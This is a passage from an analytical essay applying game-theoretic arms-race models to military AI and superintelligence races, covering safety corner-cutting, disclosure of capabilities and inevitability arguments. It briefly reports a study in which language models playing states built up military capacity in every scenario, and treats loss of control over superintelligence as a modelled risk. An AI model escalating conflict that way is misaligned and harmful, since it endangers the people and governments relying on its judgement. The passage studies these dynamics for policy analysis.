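Restraint can be the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma if the game is repeated. Suppose the two states choose again each year, and each stops showing restraint for good once it discovers the other racing. A state that races in secret gets 4 points a year instead of 3 until its rival finds out, and 2 instead of 3 afterwards. If the rival finds out after one year, racing in secret makes sense only for a state that expects the contest to end within about two years. If concealment delays discovery for five years, the contest has to last more than ten years before restraint is the better choice.

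The value of information therefore depends on the game. In a stag hunt, Jervis argues, inspection eases the problem because each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, proof of a rival's restraint gives a state no reason to show restraint itself. A state that discloses its military AI to reassure a rival is betting that the rival sees a stag hunt, or that the two will deal with each other for a long time.

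Governments don't always consider every possible outcome of an arms race. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but this was still better than letting Russia build alone, so the memorandum favoured the railway. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. There is the same gap in the claim that a state must adopt military AI because its rivals will. That claim compares keeping up with falling behind and leaves out restraint by both sides.

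### When the security dilemma is severe

A state may race without wanting to exploit anybody. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but a navy large enough to do that also threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Jervis argued that the severity of such a security dilemma depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones.

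Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. For arms races, Jervis asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If 60 cents is enough and one state adds $100 million of offensive arms, its rival can restore its security with $60 million. If the first state replies in the same proportion, it adds $36 million, the rival adds about $22 million, and the additions soon become trivial. If the figure is $1.20 instead, the replies keep growing, from $120 million to $144 million to $173 million. This matches Richardson's condition that a build-up settles if each reply is smaller than the increase that provoked it.

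Jervis's second test is whether it is better to strike first or to wait. Before 1914, most European decision makers thought that attack had the advantage. They expected a short war, reacted sharply to each other's budgets and felt strong pressure to move first. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis writes that if they had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory. The armies of 1914 acted on a belief about technology that nobody had properly tested, and beliefs about military AI are similarly untested.

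The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI favours attack or defence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats the question as unsettled and notes that in Ukraine, cheap drones and dense sensor coverage inflict ruinous losses on massed armoured assaults, which favours the defender. The Russian drones that search for targets over Kyiv favour the attacker. AI could therefore help defence on the front line and offence against cities in the same war. Software like Maven that finds targets quickly may also give an advantage to whichever side strikes first, because it can locate the other side's launchers and command posts before they move.

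For cyber conflict, *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) formalises Jervis's money test. It divides the insecurity that one more unit of offensive AI adds by the insecurity that one more unit of defensive AI removes. If the ratio is below 1, defence gets the better return. The ratio can change during the race because the attacker's AI also erodes existing defences, so a state that measures it only at the start may wrongly conclude that defence will keep its advantage.

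The second variable looks worse for AI than for most weapons. Building a fortress reveals something about a state's intentions, because a fortress can't be used to invade a neighbour. Target-recognition software reveals very little, because a program that finds armoured vehicles in drone video is useful both for stopping an invasion and for leading one. The same is true of software that plans transport, merges satellite pictures or drafts orders. Even an honest description of what such a program does would leave a rival unsure of its purpose, and the state could give it a new task with an update.

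Some uses are easier to classify as offensive or defensive. Software that guides short-range interceptors stationed around a power station is mostly defensive, although the same interceptors could cover an advancing army if they were mobile. In this case, a rival learns more from the hardware and its location than from the AI.

If military AI is nearly always hard to classify as offensive or defensive, the severity of the security dilemma depends heavily on which of the two has the advantage. Jervis argues that when defence has a large advantage, states can ignore much of what their rivals do, so it matters little that they can't tell offensive programs from defensive ones. When offence has the advantage, a state that sees an ambiguous system has good reason to assume the worst. The dilemma may therefore be mild for drones on a fortified front and severe for tools that could disable an air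 defence network in the first hour of a war.

### Four worlds in a race to superintelligence

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies game theory to a more extreme contest, in which two superpowers, such as the United States and China, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

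Four variables determine whether a state races or pauses. The capability gap is how far one state leads the other. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the loser gets nothing. The harm from losing control, C, falls on both states and is measured against a safe win worth 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Racing gives a state speed, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, whereas a win after pausing is safe.

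The table gives the payoffs for two equally capable states, calculated from the paper's formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
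| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Preemption |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Safe Harmony |

The payoffs in the first row are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. The second row, which they call Trust, is a stag hunt. Both states prefer a joint pause, but each races if it expects the other to. Pausing is the better choice for a state that is more than about 48 per cent confident its rival will pause. In the third row, which is part of Safe Harmony, pausing is better whatever the rival does. The borders between these worlds are at C values of about 1.6 and 8.9.

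The fourth world, Subversion, requires a clear leader. Suppose one state would win 95 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. It has little to gain from racing, so it pauses. The laggard has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners, so it races as long as C is below about 3.9, and the leader's caution helps it catch up.

More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier to sustain. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the borders for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then raises the chance of winning by less. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers the borders.

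The most useful result is that the same two states can be in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depending on how bad they think failure would be. The evidence is weaker for the claim that a joint pause may be closer than people assume. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and government measures, mostly from 2023 and 2024, that show growing concern about uncontrolled AI. But C is measured relative to the value of winning. If governments now both fear superintelligence more and want it more, C may not have changed.

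In the formulas, one state still wins even when both pause, so "pausing" amounts to careful development rather than a halt. A real moratorium would deny both states the prize for as long as it lasted, and a government that values the prize highly might find that harder to accept than an even chance of winning it safely.

Some of this carries over to military adoption. A state that fears accidents more than defeat has reason to hold back, a joint pause may fail for lack of trust, and a laggard may cut corners that a leader wouldn't. But adoption has no permanent winner. An army that fields a better targeting program leads only until its rival fields one, so W is small, which favours restraint. The harm from a failed program is also much smaller than the loss of control over a superintelligence, and it falls mainly on the soldiers and civilians near it instead of on both states equally. That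 makes C small too, which favours racing. Because these two changes have opposite effects, a border calculated for superintelligence doesn't show where the border lies for drones.

A choice between racing and pausing is also too coarse to describe an army that buys hundreds of systems. The army can rush its logistics software, test its targeting software for two years and decline to build autonomous weapons. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their own case and suggest a third option, in which a state continues with more attention to safety.

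### What the models leave out

All these models treat a state as a single decision maker. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over safety guardrails is hard to fit into that assumption, since the supplier of the model and its user wanted different things. Roussel and colleagues mention the American electoral cycle as another example, because a ruling party may prefer what helps it in the next election to what serves the country over decades. Two states whose leaders want restraint could still race if a service chief or a contractor on each side can start a programme without those leaders.

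A simulated state is closer than any real government to the unitary actor assumed in classic arms-race models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), language models played states. All of them tended to build up their military capacity in every scenario, even though they could have disarmed and gained political stability by doing so. This is weak support for Richardson, because the language models are long out of date and a build-up in every scenario suggests a standing inclination to arm more than it suggests a reaction to rivals' actions.

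A more serious problem with applying Richardson's model to AI is that it measures arms as a single quantity, x. That quantity can be money, warheads or ships, but James Lewis pointed out that nobody can count AI the way navies counted battleships. Spending doesn't show how well an army uses what it buys, and even the published counts of Maven's users disagree. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes national AI power as the product of several inputs, including a skilled workforce, that take different lengths of time to build. A rival can also try to block one of these inputs instead of matching the country's AI power, and Richardson's equations have no term for that.

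AI may also break the equations' assumption that fatigue makes each further unit of arms harder to add. That assumption is reasonable for battleships, but with software the first copy is expensive, the next thousand are nearly free, and every mission produces data that can improve the next version. Smith cites an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that technologies with such increasing returns should mean the end of Richardson's approach. In the example above, if cheap copying lowered a and b from 1 to 0.4, ab would be 0.16 and kl would still be 0.25. Two states that used to settle at 4 would then arm without limit, even though they feared each other no more than before. Brito and Intriligator also expected a weaker side to turn to different methods, such as terrorism, when it couldn't compete in the leader's technology.

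The classic models also leave out domestic politics, which some scholars think is the main cause of arming. The German political scientist Dieter Senghaas argued that research into how particular weapons came about makes the idea that states arm in reaction to each other "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". In his view, states follow the demands of their own armaments policy and use the rival mostly as a justification.

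Richardson's equations can account for this only through g and h, and arms levels alone can't show which explanation is true. Each country settles at 4 if k is 0.5 and g is 2, but also if k is 0 and g is 4, in which case neither responds to the other. In the first case, if each country overestimates the other's arms by 50 percent, both settle at 8 instead, and disclosure by both can bring them down to 4. In the second, the same disclosures would not change what either country builds.

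## Races in which haste endangers everyone

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt give each state only two options, but an army can choose how long to test a new program. Less testing brings the program into service sooner but makes a failure more likely. In several models, competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed. These models also include shared disaster risk, the chance that a hastily deployed technology harms all competitors and not only its user. For example, a program that wrongly reports an imminent attack could lead a government to strike first and start a war that neither side wanted.

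Some of these models are relevant to disclosure because they compare races in which competitors know each other's capabilities with races in which they don't. The earliest seemed to show that races are safer when competitors lack this knowledge. Later work found that this depends on the kind of race.

### How cutting corners wins a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. They thought the model would also apply to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

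Each team has a capability, x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is x − s, so each unit of safety slows the team by one unit, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't matter, because only the winner gets to use its AI.

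A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score, so the weakest team can beat a fully safe rival by taking enough risk if μ is 0.5, but usually can't if μ is 10.

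Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, since that is the chance that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore stays behind only if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

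The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 1.5, the laggard's is 1.1 and enmity is 0.8. The gap in capability is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If the leader chose 0.7, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.3, compared with 0.14 if the leader won. When the leader chooses 0.5, the laggard would have to go below 0.1 to win, and it already expects 0.1 from losing. The leader therefore wins, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and the expected payoffs are 0.5 for the leader and 0.1 for the laggard. If both had chosen full safety, the leader would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.2.

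A closer race is more dangerous. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.125. If the two are equal, they undercut each other on safety until none is left and disaster is certain.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others. In one, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the cut gains es × ε/μ. The cut also loses ε/2, because with two teams, each wins half the time and would then face the extra risk. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(2e), which means full safety if μ is 2 and enmity is 1. A team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to think that cutting safety will decide the race.

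In the other case, each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, so only weak teams cut corners on safety. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
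| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own. It is less clear whether teams that know their own capabilities should also learn their rivals', since this raises the risk in the second and fourth rows but lowers it in the third.

The reason is that different pairs of teams are dangerous in each case. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner has to be weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When they know both teams' capabilities, even two very strong teams will cut corners if they find they are nearly equal. As μ rises, pairs of weak teams become rarer faster than pairs of nearly equal teams. With enmity at 1 and μ at 4, the risk is about 8 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 23 per cent if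 they know both teams'.

More competitors usually increase the risk. With enmity at 1, μ at 2 and all capabilities known, the risk rises from 42 per cent with two teams to 67 per cent with five.

The strongest result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that a race is safest when nobody knows anything. This is not an argument for military secrecy, because a defence ministry already knows how good its own systems are and can't create that condition by concealing them. Concealment can only keep a race in the middle column of the table, while disclosure moves it to the right-hand one.

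### Decisiveness

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) thought this assumption too strong and replaced it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their peer-reviewed article is also closer to the military case, since it models two states competing for a powerful and dangerous military technology.

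A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level, but a lead of d in performance now gives it a 1/(1 + exp(−md)) chance of winning, where m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead raises that chance. If m is 0, each side has a 50 per cent chance whatever the lead. A lead of 0.1 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 2, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 88 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model.

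The effect is easiest to see for two states that know they are equally capable. If one of them cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, which raises its expected payoff by emsε/4. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, as before. The gain equals the loss when s = 2/(em). With enmity at 1, both states are fully safe if m is 2, but they choose a safety level of 0.4 if m is 5 and 0.1 if m is 20. The table gives the chance of disaster for three gaps in capability, calculated from the article's payoffs with enmity at 1 and both capabilities known.

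| Gap in capability | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 20 | Better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 47% | 59% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 14% | 0% |

Lower decisiveness makes a close race much safer, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage, but it can make a lopsided race more dangerous, because the laggard sometimes wins by luck. With a gap of 1 and m at 5, the laggard has a safety level of only 0.25 and wins about a fifth of the time.

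Revealing capabilities therefore has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, since the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners and the leader has little to fear, but states that learn they are close may cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and less safe when m is above 6. When m is close to 0, the two are equally safe because both states choose full safety.

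The figure of 6 applies only to that example. High decisiveness isn't always enough to make secrecy safer either. If the better performer always wins and μ is at least 1 + e, public information is the more dangerous condition only when

μ > [(1 + e)² + e²]/3e.

At an enmity of 0.5, this puts the border at about 1.67. The article prints a cube in place of the first square, which doesn't follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Those formulas also give almost the same value for the two risks, about 49.5 per cent, when the better performer always wins and the other values are those in the main example.

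Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a technology race to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive when a new technology improves on an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take. By this reasoning, the race to build the next version of a drone's guidance software may be fairly decisive, while the race to build AI that plans whole campaigns is probably not. These are guesses, since nobody has measured decisiveness (m) for any military technology.

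### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four cases, one for each combination of a wide or narrow gap between rivals and public or private information. The space race is their example of close rivals with public information. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project, and the United States had a satellite in orbit four months after the Soviet launch. South Africa is the example of secrecy preventing a race. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, without setting off a nuclear build-up among its rivals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the example of a wide and public gap, because most states can see how far behind the nuclear powers they are and don't try to catch up.

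Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to argue for disclosure. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly because it thought it was behind. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented a dangerous race.

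The later figures make this doubtful. If a wide gap calms competition, the American build-up should have slowed in 1961, when the United States discovered its lead, but the country had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The missile race supports the narrower claim that a false boast can provoke a rival. All four cases are also illustrations chosen to fit the model, and South Africa's rivals may have had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons.

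### When a laggard gambles

In both models a state chooses its safety level once. Real states can also wait, and a state that waits usually learns to use the same technology more safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) adds the option to wait. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Knowledge grows by chance, and a state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

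The draft sets the payoffs at 0 for winning, −e for losing, where e is the level of enmity, and −1 for a disaster. Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys its best system now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 per cent chance of losing. At an enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth −0.6 and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or −0.46, so the laggard deploys. At an enmity of 0.2, waiting is worth −0.2 and deploying −0.22, so it waits. It also waits at an enmity of 0.6 if its system has only a 5 per cent chance of winning, since deploying is then worth −0.61.

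This calculation leaves out the leader's choices, but the full model has the same pattern. A laggard gambles if enmity is high and its cruder technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the risk falls. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a capable, desperate laggard. The leader may also take more risk in the lopsided race, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

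This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a close race with known capabilities is the most dangerous kind. In that model, catching up only makes the race closer, but in the newer model it also gives the laggard safer ways to compete. If military AI is more like the newer model, a state that reveals a large lead may convince its rival that waiting is hopeless, instead of discouraging it.

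Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can raise the overall risk, because states then use more dangerous versions of it, an effect they call risk compensation. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, a cautious version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version has a risk above about 20 per cent, states don't use it, and they deploy the cautious version only once they are level. If its risk is below about 17 per cent, they use the most powerful version at every stage. Cutting its risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead states to accept a 16 per cent risk instead of 5 per cent.

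Once states are using the powerful version, further improvements reduce the overall risk. If enmity is so high that states would use it anyway, improvements reduce the risk from the start. A military laboratory that shares a partial fix for target recognition should therefore ask whether other armies already let the program choose targets. If they do, the fix will probably save lives. If an operator still makes that choice, the fix might be just good enough to persuade a ministry to remove the operator.

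### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also share knowledge in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a race in which two states build up knowledge on the way to a transformative breakthrough. Each new discovery brings some benefit, but research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the deal they studied, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

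The leader can pursue the breakthrough without competition, and the laggard gains knowledge without doing the research. There are also fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting. But whether the deal works can depend on the size of the gap. In one example, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one discovery, the laggard would rather try to win, and if it is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears when ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable and the final prize is large. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, because a laggard that is far behind stops trying.

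Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge with it works. The leader moves further ahead while it pays, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this won't accept the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

Some deals also work when monitoring is poor. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may still choose not to when the breakthrough is a long way off or accidents are damaging. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share one at fixed intervals. But bad luck can end such a deal, because a leader that has discovered nothing looks the same as one that is cheating.

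Stafford and Trager took the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Some scholars deny that the treaty was meant as such a bargain. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Alliances and security guarantees also helped keep that number low. Some studies find that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

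The bargain would be harder to strike for military AI. A government can give another state a power reactor without giving it a bomb, but a program that recognises vehicles for a customs service needs little change to recognise them for a drone. Testing know-how may be easier to share, because it helps a rival avoid accidents without directly improving its weapons, though the results on risk compensation are a reason for some caution in sharing it.

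### What states would be revealing

The results on public and private information cover disclosure of how capable a state is, but not of how it tests its systems or what it forbids them to do. For TR-1, the invented program that marks armoured vehicles in drone video, publishing that it finds 92 of 100 vehicles reveals capability. Publishing how many months of tests it must pass reveals safety practice, and publishing that it cannot fire reveals a limit on use. The finding that close rivals cut corners when they learn each other's capabilities is a reason for caution about publishing the detection rate, but not for keeping the testing requirement or the limit on use secret.

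Revealing safety has different effects in these models. In the earlier example, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1 and enmity at 0.8, suppose the leader makes a public, irreversible commitment to full safety. The laggard then wins by choosing a safety level just under 0.6. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 40 per cent, but the leader's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.12. A leader would therefore want the laggard to commit to full safety too, because the leader would then win with no risk of disaster.

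Whether a government should disclose its capability itself depends on facts it may not have. Disclosure should reduce the risk if the states are far apart in capability, enmity is moderate and the race isn't very decisive. It may raise the risk if they are nearly equal and small advantages decide the outcome. A government that doesn't know its rival's capability can't tell which case it is in until the two have exchanged information, and that exchange can't be undone.

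States in these models also can't choose what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix the information in advance and leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later research. In practice, the states with the most impressive results have the most reason to publish them, and a rival would take that into account. The published figure would also have to measure what matters in the race. A rival could learn little about who would win a war from TR-1's detection rate in clear weather, so publishing it might neither calm nor alarm the rival.

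### No single finish line

In all four models, one side can win the race permanently. That fits the first atomic bomb better than military AI, where no lead is permanent. Losing a military AI race therefore matters less, which in these models is the same as lower enmity. With a gap of 0.4, the leader in the first model would choose full safety if enmity were 0.3 instead of 0.8. Similarly, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect even bitter rivals to cut few corners on fighter jets and tanks, because each new version changes little.

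Without a finish line, however, both states deploy their systems, and either system can fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled this by counting the loser's safety as well as the winner's. Each state then bears only part of the consequences of its own haste, so both take more risk. Suppose neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, μ is 2, enmity is 1 and the better performer always wins. If only the winner's safety counts, there is no risk. If both states' safety counts equally, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. An army that fields a hundred systems over ten years also takes such a risk many times.

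### Who pays for a failure

Most of these calculations treat a disaster as equally bad for every competitor, which suits an accidental nuclear war but not a drone that attacks its own side's trucks. A race should be somewhat safer if failures harm mainly the state that causes them. In the first example, suppose the leader's failure leaves the laggard no worse off than the leader's success would, so the laggard gets 0.2 either way. The laggard then has less reason to overtake, and the leader can raise its safety level from 0.5 to 0.6 without losing. But Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still hold when the harm falls mainly on the state that fails. Desperate laggards still gamble, and small safety improvements can still backfire. A leader, however, no longer has to hurry to prevent its rival's disaster.

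The most doubtful assumption for weapons is that safety always reduces speed. An unreliable weapon also harms its owner, because it misses, breaks down or hits friendly troops, and soldiers who don't trust it may stop using it. Testing that finds such faults improves performance as well as safety. If testing recovers half of the speed lost to safety, the score in the first model becomes x − 0.5s, and the leader's safety level becomes Δ/(0.5e). In the example, that is 0.4/0.4, or full safety, up from 0.5. If testing recovered all of the lost speed, cutting corners would bring no advantage and neither side would do it.

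Armed forces have nevertheless accepted very high losses from their own haste. Stafford and colleagues cite the US military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Some safety measures, such as requiring a second person to approve each strike, also slow a weapon down without making it better for its owner. An army has strong reasons to fix a program that fires on its own vehicles, but weaker reasons to fix one that mistakes tractors for tanks, because most of the harm from that error falls on civilians. Competition is most likely to cut short the testing that would catch this second kind of error.

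## Whether competition makes adoption unavoidable

Models of hasty races take it for granted that every competitor wants the technology, and ask only how carefully each will develop it. Many officials assume the same about real armed forces. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI gives armed forces a large advantage.
2. Rivals will take that advantage.
3. No state can check whether a rival is holding back.
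4. Falling behind is worse than the risks of adopting AI.
5. Every state must therefore adopt it.

In *AI Is Already at War* (2023), Michèle Flournoy, once the Pentagon's head of policy, argues much of this case for the United States. She thinks a halt to American AI is impossible because the mathematics is public and the skills are widespread. She also thinks a halt would be a mistake, because China is working hard to overtake the United States in military AI and may not accept the same ethical limits on autonomous weapons. She concludes that the Pentagon must speed up adoption or risk losing its military superiority. Flournoy discloses in the essay that she has advised two companies whose AI the US military uses.

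The conclusion could mean that armed forces will use some AI, or that no state can refuse any particular use that a rival might adopt. The first, weaker claim is almost certainly true, since military AI includes software that schedules repairs. The stronger claim matters more for policy, because a government that accepts it has no reason to debate whether a program should choose targets. Evidence for the weaker claim doesn't support the stronger one. An army's use of AI to order spare parts, for example, doesn't show that it must build drones that find and attack targets on their own. Flournoy herself doesn't make the stronger claim, and writes that the bar for safety must stay very high when AI plays a role in the use of force.

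### Why rivals copy each other

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the standard explanation for military imitation in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher authority protects states from each other, so each has to look after itself, and those that do so badly suffer. States therefore copy what works for the most successful power. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other continental powers and Japan copied its general staff, the corps of officers who planned its campaigns. Britain and the United States didn't, according to Waltz, because they were outside the immediate competition.

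His example gives some support to the argument that adoption is inevitable, but the countries that copied Prussia's general staff had seen Prussia win two wars. Many of the systems that armies are now rushing to buy have no such record. Britain and the United States also went without a general staff until the early 1900s. Britain's poor start in the Boer War helped persuade it to create one, so waiting was harmful but not fatal.

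*On Technological Determinism* (Dafoe, 2015) defends the view that technology follows its own path and shapes society more than society shapes it. Most scholars of technology reject this view because they can always find people who chose one design over another. Dafoe replies that economic and military competition limits which choices last. Societies that adopt more effective technology tend to outlast, conquer or inspire the others, so the range of outcomes narrows even if many people dislike the result.

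Dafoe also argued that determinism is more plausible across many societies over a long period, while individual choices are easier to see at a smaller scale. By that reasoning, it would be surprising if no major army used AI to guide drones in 2050, but that doesn't mean a ministry has to let TR-1, the hypothetical program that marks vehicles for an operator, start firing by itself next spring.

The pressure is greatest in a war for survival. In Ukraine, an army that refused on-board guidance would lose many of its drones to jamming. Even Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of an AI race, write that both armies there deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. States at peace can postpone such use much more easily.

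### What copying costs

Rivals may want an innovation and still fail to adopt it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must change to use it. Under his adoption-capacity theory, a military finds change easier if it spends more on experiments, is younger as an organisation and defines its main task broadly.

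Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to fight in a new way. Navies knew after the Pacific war what carriers could do, yet few built fleets around them. The Soviet Union invested in submarines and long-range missiles that could sink American carriers, and smaller states relied on allies. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs very little, but some older armed groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it because it didn't suit how they already operated.

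The carriers show that the inevitability argument also has to assume that copying a rival is the best reply. Suppose a state thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival will field autonomous drone swarms. If the rival does and the state has no answer, the state loses 10. Building its own swarms would prevent that loss but cost 4, including accidents. Jammers and interceptors would cost 1 and reduce the loss to 3. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 10, or 6, from doing nothing, 4 from copying, and 1 + 0.6 × 3, or 2.8, from the countermeasures. A ministry that compares only copying and doing nothing will build swarms, even though the countermeasures are better. The interceptors may well need AI too, which supports the weak claim but not the strong one.

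Horowitz applied his theory to AI in 2018. He expected AI with civilian uses to spread quickly, because companies pay to develop it, and purely military AI to spread more slowly. In either case, organisation is likely to be the harder obstacle. The US military was the richest in the world and its leaders wanted AI, but Flournoy describes a Pentagon with too few people who could test or buy it, unfinished data systems, and procurement staff whose experience was in buying submarines and jets. Congress also fixed most budgets in advance, so a tool that appeared in 2023 might have had to wait for the 2025 budget.

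### How large and how lasting the advantage is

The advantage from military AI varies by use, and the usual evidence for it is weak. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, writes that AI let the Israeli army go from finding 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. That is a 730-fold increase, but outsiders don't know how many of those targets were correct. The Pentagon's count of 13,000 targets struck with Maven's help in Iran similarly measures activity rather than how much the strikes advanced American aims.

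An advantage in AI may also be brief. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI kept quiet about how it built o1, a model released in September 2024 that reasoned through problems before answering. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

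An army that delays adopting AI can catch up faster in some areas than in others, since it can license a model much faster than it can gather combat data or train its officers. Waiting a year to license the model may even help, because the army can probably get a better one whose faults others have found.

The premise that nobody can check a rival's restraint is mostly true of software, but it matters only if cheating would do serious harm before anyone discovered it. A state has good reason to fear a hidden program for shutting down air defences but little reason to fear one for scheduling repairs, and the inevitability argument does not distinguish between such uses.

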